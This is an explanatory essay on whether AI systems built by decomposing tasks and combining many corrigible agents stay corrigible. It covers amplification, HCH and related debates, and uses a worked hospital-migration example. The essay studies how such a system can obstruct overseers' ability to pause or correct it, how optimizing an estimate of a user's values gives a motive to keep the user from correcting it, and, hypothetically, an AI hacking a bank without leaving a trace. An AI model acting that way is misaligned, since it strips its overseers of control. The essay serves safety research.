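# Corrigibility when tasks are decomposed and recombined

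## What does it mean to decompose a task, and what is corrigibility?

Task decomposition means splitting a hard task into smaller ones, doing each separately and combining the results. AI safety researchers have proposed it as a way for people to supervise work that is too large or difficult for them to judge as a whole. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its overseers inspect, correct, redirect or stop it, and to help them do so. The researcher Paul Christiano has proposed building a very capable system out of many calls to a weaker one, reasoning that if the weaker system is corrigible, the capable one should be too. This does not necessarily follow, because a whole can lack a property that each of its parts has.

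A query is a task that someone gives the system, and a subquery is a smaller task that the system splits off and answers separately. A node is one agent answering one query. Its asker is the user or the node above it that posed the query. Recombination means building the answer to a query from the answers to its subqueries.

### Why split a task at all

Training or checking an AI system requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can do this for a game of Go, and a person can do it for photograph labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do such a job or understand enough of it to judge another's attempt. Waiting for the results would show whether an answer was good, but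 would take years. People usually use a measurable proxy instead, such as user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit, but a system that optimizes the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate the people who give the ratings.

They illustrate their solution with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Few people could say at a glance which is better, but a person can ask what each design costs, whom it serves and what might go wrong with it. The question of cost splits into construction, upkeep and disruption to the city, and construction splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The smallest tasks are no bigger than jobs people do every day. Somebody still has to put the answers together, which requires value judgements about which risks to accept and how to weigh benefits against costs. Christiano and Amodei, presenting the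 method for OpenAI, described it as indirect supervision of tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly.

Decomposition has had mixed results in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites an early success from 2021, when Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise whole books recursively with human feedback. More recently, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had Google's Gemini model split oversight tasks into subqueries, answer the ones it was confident about and leave the rest to human raters. Across 3,957 items, the raters' majority answers were correct 64.5% of the time with this help, compared with 62.5% without it. But on the items Gemini got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so they caught fewer of its errors. This may reflect the pre-filled answers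 more than decomposition itself. On one of the eight datasets, Gemini had answered 96% of the subqueries, which left the raters mostly reviewing its work. The comparison between conditions is also observational.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that decomposition helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question whether this holds for the research tasks they care about, which concern whether a new AI system is safe. They also say that recombination gets difficult when the errors in the pieces are correlated.

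Developers now also split tasks to make models more capable, a purpose unrelated to oversight. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) studies models that call themselves on subqueries and discard the intermediate reasoning once a subquery returns its answer. Discarding it keeps mistakes in that reasoning from affecting the rest of the work, but unless someone keeps a log, the asker receives the answer without the reasoning behind it.

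### Amplification, distillation and their limit

Christiano's scheme alternates two operations. Amplification combines many calls to a weaker agent into a slower and more capable system. Distillation trains one model to imitate that system, so that the process can start again from a better agent. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains the loop with a personal assistant:

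1. A person, H, trains a first model, A[0], to do an assistant's work as H would do it. A[0] has no new abilities, but it is fast, and H can run many copies.
2. H takes on a bigger job with the copies as staff. One finds a time for the team meeting, another sorts out lunch, a third balances the budget, and H combines what comes back. Cotra writes this larger system as Amplify(H, A[0]).
3. A new model, A[1], learns to produce quickly what Amplify(H, A[0]) produced slowly.
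4. H goes back to work with copies of A[1], and the result trains A[2].

The procedure is A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])). Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, in which a slow search through possible moves improves on the network's first guesses and the network then learns to predict the search's result. The gains compound quickly. If A[0] imitates one person perfectly and H consults two copies in each round, then A[1] imitates a team of three, A[2] a team of seven, and A[10] a team of 2,047.

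Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items has run k times. The answer for 2k shuffles can be found by asking where the item lands after k, then asking the same question about that position. The model began by answering at random, then learned the cases the expert could settle unaided, then the cases built from those, and so on. It learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions where the other model needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, the "expert" was a hand-written program. The experiments are evidence that the loop is stable, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

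Training the distilled model discards the tree of subqueries as a by-product. The model learns to go from query to answer, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole, so an overseer who wants to inspect the reasoning node by node has to do so before distillation.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering queries with access to a model M. If every distillation in the loop were perfect, repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) would lead, in the limit, to a model that further training leaves unchanged. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to consult. Expanding this recursion gives an enormous tree of people putting queries to one another.

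Nobody can build HCH, because it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and endless training. It is also not fully defined for every way of using it. If a person passed each query on unchanged, the result would be an infinite chain in which nobody does any work. When queries lead back to themselves, more than one pattern of answers fits the definition. These problems don't arise if everyone answers what they can and passes down only queries smaller than the one they received. HCH is still useful because it excludes learning errors. Any flaw in it comes from the people or from the way their answers combine, so better training would not fix it. Hubinger therefore treats its safety as depending on who the people are and what policy they follow.

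In HCH, the person at the top reads the whole query. Meta-execution is a form of amplification in which no single node sees the whole input or the whole line of reasoning. Each node receives a short message in which pointers replace any large pieces of data. It can open a pointer, start a new agent, send an agent a message and read the reply, or send its own answer upward and stop. To find the smallest number in a long list, a node might split the list in two and give a new agent a pointer to each part. It would then look only at the two numbers they return. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses part of a fixed budget. The node divides this budget among the agents it calls and must reply when it runs out.

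Each node is given a narrow view because an elaborate input that could mislead a person may do less harm if no node sees all of it. This idea is called security amplification. The drawback is that the group loses skills that can't be broken into steps. When a group translates a French sentence this way, no member reads the whole sentence, and the translation is worse. Ought, a non-profit that worked on this kind of decomposition in 2018 under the name factored cognition, designed isolated workspaces in which each person would spend perhaps 15 minutes on one query. It expected trouble with exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook, where a reader normally relies on concepts learned over weeks.

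### Two senses of corrigibility

The narrower sense comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They start from a problem of incentives. An agent that pursues a fixed goal will usually achieve less of it if people change the goal or switch the agent off, so by default it has a reason to resist both. A corrigible agent, as they define it, does at least the following:

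1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It keeps the whole system open to correction and shutdown by the programmers, including when it builds new subsystems or changes itself.

They then restate the fourth item: a corrigible agent may create new agents only if those are also corrigible. They introduce this with "That is", as if the two versions were equivalent, but the original item concerns the programmers' control over the entire system, while the restatement concerns each new agent individually. The two would be equivalent if corrigible agents always added up to a corrigible system. The paper does not argue for this, and did not need to, because its subject is a single agent with a shutdown button.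 Even for a single agent, none of the designs the paper examines meets all its requirements, one of which is that the agent build only subagents that also obey shutdown commands.

Recent technical work mostly uses the term in this sense. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) defines corrigible goals as those that allow changes requested through designated channels. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference to people and access to the off-switch above task performance.

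Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word far more broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions, clarify his preferences, and keep effective control of his resources. Respecting an off-switch is a special case, since an agent that acts on its overseer's present wishes turns off when the overseer wants it off. Because the broad sense also requires a good deal of active help, an agent could obey every shutdown command and still not be corrigible if it failed to keep its user informed.

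Both senses of corrigibility need some adjustment inside a tree of queries. Soares and colleagues assume the overseers are programmers, and Christiano assumes the overseer is the user, but most nodes never deal with either because their asker is usually another node. For a single node, then, corrigibility means being honest and cooperative towards its asker, and the user's control over the whole tree depends on that cooperation being maintained all the way to the top. An off-switch on a node matters little, since the node stops when it replies. But the user may badly need to stop a plan or other product of the tree once people or machines have begun to carry it out.

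### The argument by induction

Amplification, distillation and corrigibility together yield a short argument for safety, in the form mathematicians call induction:

- *Base:* the first agent, A[0], is corrigible.
- *Amplification:* if A[n] is corrigible, so is Amplify(H, A[n]).
- *Distillation:* if Amplify(H, A[n]) is corrigible, so is the model A[n+1] that learns from it.
- *Conclusion:* every A[n] is corrigible, however capable it has become.

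Cotra's list of conditions that the scheme seems to need includes close versions of the two middle premises, but she writes about alignment (roughly, that a system pursues what its users want) rather than corrigibility. Christiano proposed corrigibility as the property to preserve from round to round, partly because he expects a corrigible system to notice and repair small drifts in its own values.

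The base premise is the weakest, requiring only an agent that does ordinary work much as a decent person would. The distillation premise depends on machine learning, specifically whether a trained model will do what its teacher would have done on unfamiliar inputs, and whether it is really trying to. Hubinger suggests having Amp(M) periodically inspect M for deception during training. The amplification premise, the one examined here, involves no learning, so it could be false even of HCH, where every copy is perfect.

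The early writings offer little support for it. Cotra reasons that each copy of A[0] still makes every decision just as a human assistant would, so "we can hope" the larger system preserves alignment. Ought made a similar point about its workspaces, that a bad outcome would have to emerge from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. It called this a better starting point than other methods offer, but far from a guarantee. Both argue from the soundness of each step to the soundness of the whole.

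### A hospital changes its records system

To test the premise, suppose a hospital wants to replace its patient records system. Its director gives an amplified system a single query, "Plan the move." The hospital's board stays in charge and can pause, change or cancel the move at any time. Every node in the tree is corrigible towards its asker.

The node at the top cannot plan the whole move in one sitting, so it poses four subqueries, one after another.

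- *What does the hospital want from the move?* The node that takes this may split it further, into what doctors and nurses need, what the law requires and what the budget allows. Suppose it answers that no record may go missing, no ward may lose sight of its prescriptions, and the work should finish before winter.
- *Which schedule serves those aims best?* This node receives the list of aims. It might have one node below it examine a switch in a single night and another examine a move ward by ward, and settle on eight weekends, with the emergency department last.
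- *What could interrupt that schedule?* This node receives the schedule. It can divide the search by source, giving equipment to one node, suppliers to another and people to a third.
- *How can the hospital avoid those interruptions?* This node receives the schedule and the list of possible interruptions, and returns a measure against each.

The top node then combines the four answers into one plan, with dates, tasks and precautions, and gives it to the director. No other node received more than its own subquery and the material that came with it. For instance, the node that chose the precautions never received the list of aims.

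## How can corrigible parts make an incorrigible whole?

In an essay on security amplification, Christiano himself wrote in passing that a group of corrigible individuals need not be corrigible, and he called this an important open question. Apart from members who fail by chance or because some input corrupts them, he saw two main dangers: habits can spread through a group by selection, and a group can carry out a harmful search that no member intended. He did not think the list was complete.

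### Habits that spread by selection

A large tree of nodes produces an enormous number of messages, and nodes will reuse some ways of phrasing a question or framing an answer more than others. Christiano worries that this reuse works like natural selection. Patterns that are more likely to be repeated survive, and after enough repetition a pattern might act like an agent with its own aims.

He gives no example, but we can imagine a mild one. Suppose the nodes that plan projects can look up old plans, and tend to copy the ones that clients approved quickly. Clients approve a plan faster when it leaves them fewer decisions. After a few hundred projects, most plans will leave clients very little to decide, although no node tried to reduce anyone's say. The pattern is also stable, because a plan that offers more choices takes longer to approve, so nodes copy it less often.

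Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, described a worse case in 2018. A big enough group might end up running a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps those that score best. If the score is the members' approval, and the candidates become much smarter than the members, Yudkowsky expects the winners to be those that manipulate the members into approving.

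Christiano thought this problem was probably solvable, because methods for making individuals more reliable and harder to attack also work on groups. He admitted that the tools for analysing such groups were missing and that he found the subject confusing, so his reply is a plan for research. The project-planning habit suggests how hard the analysis could be, because every plan in the series is acceptable and only the trend is a problem.

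### Optimization by accident

The other danger takes only two steps. When someone asks the system what it should do, a node poses the subquery "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then poses a second, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each subquery looks reasonable on its own, but together they make the system optimize for a fixed estimate of what the user cares about.

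A user who found out where the estimate of their values was wrong would correct it, and the corrected system would then do things that score worse on the original estimate. So the behaviour that scores best on the original estimate may well include keeping the user from finding out. Christiano made a similar point about single agents in his 2017 essay on corrigibility. If an agent accepts correction only because this serves long-term values that it shares with its overseer, a slight difference between their values makes them adversaries.

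The two attitudes to V* lead to different behavior. Suppose, for illustration, that V* has a 90% chance of being right, acting on a wrong V* would do the user 100 units of harm, and the bother of being asked to check it counts as 2 units. A node that maximizes V* counts the 2 as a pure loss and doesn't ask. A node that treats V* as a guess expects asking to prevent 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of harm, so it asks. This protection ends if the system later becomes 99% sure of V*, because asking would then prevent only 1 expected unit of harm, less than the 2 units of bother, and this node would stop asking too.

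Christiano explained his remedy in the discussion below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. The node should ask what to do given that V* is its best guess about the user's values. A good answer considers what the node could still learn and that V* is supposed to describe somebody else's values. It also excludes certain steps. If a node reasons backwards from its goal and arrives at making sure some "meddlesome human" can't stop it, it should recognise that the step is bad.

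Even for a small job like making the user some toast, Christiano would not have a node ask for the fastest way to do it. The node should ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for a method and its pros and cons. When a commenter suggested that a milder search or a better model of the user might make the original wording acceptable, Christiano disagreed, writing, "It's just not a good question to be asking."

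This reply makes the amplification premise of the induction harder to satisfy. Christiano's remedy requires whoever splits a task to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble and to avoid them, and he said that being sensible is not enough. Nobody has written that knowledge down, and Christiano said he did not know exactly what the overseer should do, although he thought carrying the concern for corrigibility through the whole tree looked feasible. He also expected that such a tree would have to be larger to give answers of the same quality.

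### How the hospital's plan goes wrong

The plan for the hospital's new records system contains the same mistake, spread over four subqueries. The node that looks for interruptions caused by people is thorough. It reports that a technician might fall ill, a ward might refuse to switch over on its scheduled weekend, and the board might pause the move. All of this is true, and leaving out the board would be dishonest. The parent node then merges this list with the ones for equipment and suppliers.

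The node that chooses precautions receives the schedule and the merged list, which includes a pause by the board alongside a sick technician and a power cut. It proposes a deputy for the technician and a generator for the power cut. To guard against a pause, it proposes what many project managers would: having the board approve all eight weekends in one vote, signing a supplier contract that charges heavily for delays, and ending the licence for the old system after the first weekend so that nobody is tempted to go back.

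The top node assembles all this into a plan, and the director finds it competent and accepts it. On the third weekend, a nurse notices that the new system displays some doses incorrectly, and the board wants to stop. The board has as much authority as before, but it has already voted and has no meeting scheduled, a pause will cost a great deal, and the wards that have moved have no old system to return to. Stopping has become slow and expensive, even though nobody has disobeyed the board or hidden anything from it.

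The top node had both the aims and the precautions, so it could have caught this, and a careful one perhaps would have. But its job at that point was to combine the answers, the aims it had received did not mention the board, and a real plan of this kind might list a hundred precautions. The node that chose the precautions was better placed to catch the problem, because it was the one working out how to keep people from stopping the plan. However, its subquery described a pause as an interruption, and it had no information that the hospital wanted the board to stay free to pause the plan.

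Rewording the subqueries helps. The top node could ask what might interrupt the schedule other than a decision by the board, and ask separately how the plan can make a pause easy. But nodes further down write their own subqueries. One may ask how to prevent a gap between the third and fourth weekends, and the exception for the board is lost unless every node on the way passes it on.

Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, gives a shorter example in which an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another pursues views without understanding how they relate to revenue, for instance by counting each view three times. Zhu wrote the FAQ after many conversations with Christiano, who had no major disagreements with it. Zhu calls it an open question whether amplification preserves alignment.

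### What no node understands

Yudkowsky's main objection is more fundamental than the problem of badly worded subqueries. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, producing replies that make sense to Chinese speakers. Searle concluded that following rules is not understanding. Yudkowsky concludes instead that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person in it doesn't. The person also can't express their own taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant.

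Christiano had told Yudkowsky that a large amplified system, before distillation, might consist of people who each live for a single day and pass messages between numbered phones, without anyone knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argues that an agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands. If good people operate the parts of a computer by hand, their goodness does not make the program it runs good. Letting them write a different symbol whenever they felt morally obliged to would not help, because they can't tell which symbol would make things better.

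Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Suppose each agent knows only arithmetic and can learn some algebra before its day is over. Yudkowsky could not see how any number of such agents would invent the method, except by running a program none of them understood. In that case, the program's aims would be the ones that mattered. He granted that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, but thought that the scheme as described to him did not allow for one. He concluded that the scheme needs a narrower assumption than "aligned parts make an aligned whole", and said he did not know what Christiano's assumption was.

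Christiano replied that he had never relied on aligned parts alone. In the discussion of Dai's post, he said that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. In his view, particular optimization pressures in a system produce misalignment, so the task is to start with agents free of harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization together, and that if they do, the scheme faces the original problem again. He thought the real dispute was whether cognitive work can be decomposed without this happening. He proposed settling it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results, and running the experiment.

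He also answers the point about understanding, although he gave that answer to Dai. The people in the tree don't have to understand every fact it uses. A node can work with an observation such as "when X happens, Y tends to follow" without knowing why. But they do have to understand the optimization, because they supply it. This requires much less than a global picture. In the hospital, the node choosing precautions did not need to know anything about databases. Knowing what the hospital wanted from the list of interruptions would have been enough.

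The hospital case still gives Yudkowsky some support, since the plan went wrong over a fact that any of the nodes could have understood, and capable agents can lack context too. The example of Hessian-free optimization illustrates his point vividly, but it is less convincing the more each agent knows, because an agent that already knew calculus could judge much more of the work for itself.

Yudkowsky also argues that the proposal assumes what it sets out to provide. If people could inspect single steps of reasoning for properties that add up to a corrigible whole, they would already know enough to build a corrigible system directly. He compares the indirect approach to building an aeroplane by combining birds into ever larger platforms. Christiano partly agreed, saying that any safe method of amplification could probably also be used to build a safe but very expensive AI that doesn't use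 amplification. He took this as a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. He called combining agents without introducing new incorrigible optimization "tricky", and could see why somebody might think it was the whole problem.

### Does a sense of corrigibility need the whole task?

Translation by meta-execution suffers because translators can apply their knowledge only to whole sentences. Dai argues that a person's sense of what is corrigible may have the same limit. When he tries to be corrigible, he finds that he forms a picture of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for a course of action that balances the request against the user's values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control. He can't say exactly how he does any of this. If the skill works only on a whole request with its background, nodes that each see a fragment can't use it, even if their intentions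 are good.

Dai expected such a system to take language too literally and misread its users without realising it, just as people with a shallow grasp of a language often miss that a sentence is ambiguous. A big enough tree might compensate by learning about helpfulness from books and from people outside the system, but he thought the same dilemma would return. Short messages would not draw out what those people know, and elaborate ones could corrupt them as they could the overseer. He also did not see why anyone should prefer this to training a model on the material directly if the lower nodes can do only literal-minded work.

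Christiano considered this objection reasonable but not decisive. Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "corrigibility". Dai later added a note to the post saying that he had not used the word quite as Christiano does. He had taken it to require something close to a human's ability to model the user and notice ambiguity, while Christiano meant a system that helps as well as it can, with no minimum level of skill.

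In one example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into the user's bank without leaving a trace, unaware that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano would call that a failure of competence that a capable system should easily avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it had left no trace because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it had cut back the usual ways of getting feedback. An agent has to do these things actively, which in his view makes them much easier to rule out.

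This answers much of Dai's objection, since a clumsy system can still accept correction, but it doesn't resolve the hospital example. Christiano's test depends on why the system did something. The tree chose the single vote and the penalty clause because they make a pause less likely, which is the kind of reason his test is meant to catch. But no node had a motive to weaken the board, so checking each node's motives individually would reveal nothing wrong.

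One commenter in the same discussion described a trade-off in how much information nodes receive. Nodes with more information are more competent and better able to predict what keeps a user in control, but they may start optimizing for something bad. Limiting nodes to a narrow set of queries may avoid that, but then they lack information about what the user needs. The commenter was unsure whether any setting in between would be both competent enough and safe enough.

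### Corrigible to whom?

Each node in the hospital tree served its asker. In another exchange with Dai, Christiano confirmed that this is what he means by corrigibility inside amplification. To build a system that serves a user called Alice, developers would put a query at the top of the tree such as "What should the agent do next, to be corrigible to Alice?" Alice's protection then depends on that wording and on the people who chose it. In Christiano's example, the overseer is an engineer at Google and the user is a visitor to Google's website, who gets a corrigible system only to the extent that the engineer wants them to have one.

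Dai doubted that "corrigible" was still the right word, because Alice can't modify Google's system or shut it down, and it would refuse to give her its source code or tell her how to hack into a bank. He suggested distinguishing full from limited corrigibility, or simply saying that the system is helpful as far as Google's policies allow.

The condition on the engineer also applies to every node that poses a subquery. If a node asks for something that works against the user, the nodes below it will help, honestly and well. If each node poses four subqueries, a node with three levels beneath it directs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 others. The node that asks doesn't have to be malicious. In the hospital case, it merely called the board's decision an interruption, and the node below it caused the harm by cooperating when a less cooperative node might have objected.

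Zhu's FAQ considers a related worry, in which someone delegates oversight to a well-meaning assistant, who delegates it to another, and so on for a hundred layers. The FAQ concedes that by default the last assistant will have a badly distorted idea of what the first person cares about. It answers that the chain should preserve caution instead of a set of values. An assistant that is unsure what its overseer would approve of asks, and the question is passed up the chain until someone can answer it. That should help with vague subqueries, but an assistant won't ask about a subquery that seems clear, as "How can the hospital avoid those interruptions?" did.

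In the exchange about Alice, Christiano also said he was less convinced than he had been that corrigibility is the right concept for what happens inside amplification, although he still favoured it for describing how the finished system behaves towards people. The induction uses a single property for both. If the nodes have one property and the user needs the system to have another, the argument must also show that the first leads to the second, and neither version of the induction so far does this.

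### A counterexample with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the general problem to a few symbols. A system has a set of capabilities A, and rules state which capabilities together produce a further one. The closure of A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach by applying the rules as often as it likes. A system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Take two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden one, f, and the single rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then:

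- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the two together are not. This result depends on a rule with two inputs. If every rule had just one input, the two agents together could reach only what one or the other could reach alone.

Spera calls the example "intentionally minimal" and says that the mathematics behind it is not new. Security researchers have known for decades that individually harmless permissions or requests can combine into something harmful. Spera's contribution is to apply this idea to AI agents and conclude that a developer who checks components only individually has no formal guarantee about the system they form. Some of the further theory is less secure than the example. One theorem states that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, but in the example u₂ adds one capability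 to an empty system and two to a system that already has u₁.

The hospital plan fits the pattern fairly well. A complete list of what could stop the move is harmless on its own, and so is skill at preventing whatever is on a list, but together they produce a plan that obstructs the board. However, the example refutes only the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, which Christiano doesn't hold. Also, Spera's capabilities are inert and combine whenever they are in the same place, whereas a corrigible agent can notice what is happening and object. The main argument for preservation relies on agents doing that.

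### The basin of attraction

In his essay on corrigibility, Christiano argues that corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible over time. An ordinary goal-directed agent with slightly wrong values would build successors that share those values, so the error would persist or grow. A corrigible agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences would still want its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences, because even an agent with a rough idea of them knows that the overseer would like that idea to become more accurate. A range of imperfect starting points therefore leads towards the same place, and Christiano calls this range a "basin of attraction". He compares a series of AI systems, each designing the next, to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal.

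The argument depends on the agent being able to tell what its overseer would object to, which Christiano thinks is comparatively easy. An agent can predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they dislike being lied to, without an accurate model of human values. Judging whether someone is being misled should also be easier than devising a clever deception. He admits the picture is simplified, since some small changes to a mind would surely take it out of the corrigible region, and says designers have to make such changes unlikely.

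Christiano applies this to amplification. As agents combine into more powerful ones, their values may drift. He writes that the compound agent "will continue to attempt to correct and manage that drift" unless the drift becomes large enough to disrupt corrigibility. He calls this an important part of his optimism about the scheme. If small errors get repaired, it is enough to look for the occasional large failure.

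Yudkowsky doubts that there is such a basin even for one agent. He thinks deferring to someone else's judgement is as unnatural for a mind as believing that 51 is a prime number. One could perhaps design a superintelligence that kept this belief while reasoning well about everything else, but nearly everything it learned would conflict with it, and training on human examples would be very unlikely to produce such a mind. Christiano, by contrast, expects corrigible behaviour to be easy to learn. Neither had a formal definition of corrigibility. Christiano gave perhaps 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of it that people could state in advance and that would matter in analysing AI systems.

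Groups would face a separate difficulty even if Christiano were right about individuals. When a single agent corrects its own drift, it holds the current plan, some idea of what the overseer wants, and a disposition to close the gap between them. In a tree, these may all be in different nodes. The compound agent will try to correct the drift only if some node receives a query that leads it to do so. In the hospital example, every node had the right disposition, but the plan drifted from "finish before winter" to treating the board as a hazard, and no node had the task of comparing the two.

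A simple model, which is not Christiano's, shows why it matters whether drift is noticed and corrected. Let d be the system's distance from what its user wants, starting at 0. Suppose each round of amplification and distillation leaves a fraction c of the previous distance uncorrected and adds an error of 1, so that the new distance is c·d + 1. If the system repairs half its drift each round, c is 0.5 and the distance never exceeds 2. If nobody sees the drift, c is 1 and the distance after n rounds is n. With a basin 5 units wide, the first system stays inside indefinitely and the second leaves in the sixth round, even though all the agents in both may be equally willing to make corrections.

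The obvious remedy is to add a node that only looks for drift, by reading the finished plan and asking whether the board would object to anything in it. By Christiano's reasoning this is an easy judgement, and it would probably work for a plan of a few pages. But the check must also be decomposed if the plan is too long for one reader, or if the system uses meta-execution, which rules out such a reader. A single vote, a penalty clause and an expired licence are each ordinary, and the obstacle they create shows only when someone considers them together. A plan with 100 precautions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. A tree can check all of these but not every possible combination, so some node has to decide which ones to examine. That node needs a good idea of where the danger lies, and it has to get this idea from answers that other nodes have already condensed.

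## Do rare failures grow or shrink when many answers are combined?

In the hospital example, the plan went wrong even though every node was corrigible. Real nodes will also sometimes fail outright, and Christiano distinguishes failures that happen by chance from failures that a particular input triggers. He imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and, as a triggered failure, that a clever argument persuades him to sabotage the project. Consulting ten copies of him would help against the urge, because the other nine probably wouldn't feel it that day, but it wouldn't help against the argument, which would persuade all ten.

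### One bad node among many

Suppose each node fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, and one bad answer is enough to spoil the result. A tree of n nodes then fails with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For ten nodes this is 9.6%. A tree with three levels below the top node, where every node above the bottom level has four subqueries, has 85 nodes and fails 57% of the time. When the risks are small, the total is roughly their sum, and cryptographers add up errors in much the same way in composition proofs.

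The growth compounds when amplification and distillation alternate. If every round combines ten agents and the distilled model fails as often as the combined system, a failure rate of one in a million rises to one in 100,000 after the first round and to 63% after six.

One bad answer doesn't always spoil the result, because the asker may notice it or it may concern a detail. But a tree meant to outperform its members has to rely on many answers that nobody checks. Christiano wrote that if reliability can't be restored along the way, cascading failures could well be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

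### Three agents and a vote

His remedy is reliability amplification. He models an unreliable agent as a lottery: with probability 1 − ε it yields an aligned agent, and with probability ε an adversary. The procedure is:

1. Draw three agents.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

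If all three agents are aligned, the action will be fine. If two or more are adversaries, which happens with probability of about 3ε², the group fails. The probability of exactly one adversary is about 3ε. In that case, picking a proposal at random would select the adversary's a third of the time, for an overall error of about ε, the same as for a single agent. But if the two aligned agents recognise each other's proposals as good and approve them, the adversary's proposal is never chosen and the overall error falls to about 3ε². For ε = 1% this is 0.03%, and the chance that at least one of ten such groups fails is about 0.3% instead of 10%.

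In this best case, a round of amplification that combines ten groups of three changes the failure rate from ε to about 30ε², which is an improvement only if the agents already fail less than 1/30 of the time. A failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, while a rate of 5% rises to 7.5% after one.

Aligned agents may be only somewhat better than chance at spotting a bad proposal. If the adversary wins one time in ten instead of one in three, the error falls only to 0.3ε. Repeating the vote reduces the error further, but each repetition also reduces capability, because the agents spend time arguing that they could have spent on the task. Christiano writes R for the factor by which a vote improves reliability and Δ for the capability it loses. Combining agents to make them more capable gains Δ′ but worsens reliability by a factor of R′. The scheme makes progress if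 Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R. For example, if combining agents makes them ten times less reliable and each vote makes them three times more reliable, undoing the loss takes slightly more than two votes, so the capability gained by combining has to exceed the capability lost to those votes. Christiano thought this condition plausible but far from certain.

Engineers have long protected computers from faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. This works because every working computer returns the same number, but a task like "Plan the move" has many good answers. Christiano considers an agent that picks at random among 100 answers, 99 of them good. Copies of this agent will nearly always disagree, even when all their answers are good. If they can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%.

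The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A lone adversary that can't get its own proposal accepted can still influence which of the other two is chosen. Aligned agents can compensate if the adversary is no cleverer than they are, but a much cleverer one could favour a proposal whose flaw is too subtle for them to see.

Sequences of decisions are harder still. Suppose three agents each plan a different way to move the hospital's records over eight weekends, then vote on what to do on the first. The winning step makes sense only as part of the plan it came from. If the agent that made that plan fails on the fourth weekend, the other two don't know how the plan was supposed to continue. Christiano says the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on. Errors in such sequences also lead to more errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More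 Reliable* (2026) examines AI agents doing software engineering, computer use and scientific work over 20 to 200 steps, and reports that one wrong step makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

### A million correct moves

Voting can work very well when answers are easy to compare. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, play the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model gave it the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and produced one move. The system repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. Every move chosen this way was correct.

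A system can repeat a call until one move leads by k votes. If each call returns the wrong move with probability e, and only one wrong move competes with the right one, the wrong move wins with probability eᵏ/(eᵏ + (1 − e)ᵏ). When e = 0.001 and k = 3, this is about one in a billion, low enough for a task of a million moves. But on a step where e = 0.6, the wrong move wins 77% of the time with k = 3 and 98% of the time with k = 10. Voting therefore works only if the right answer is the model's most frequent answer on every step.

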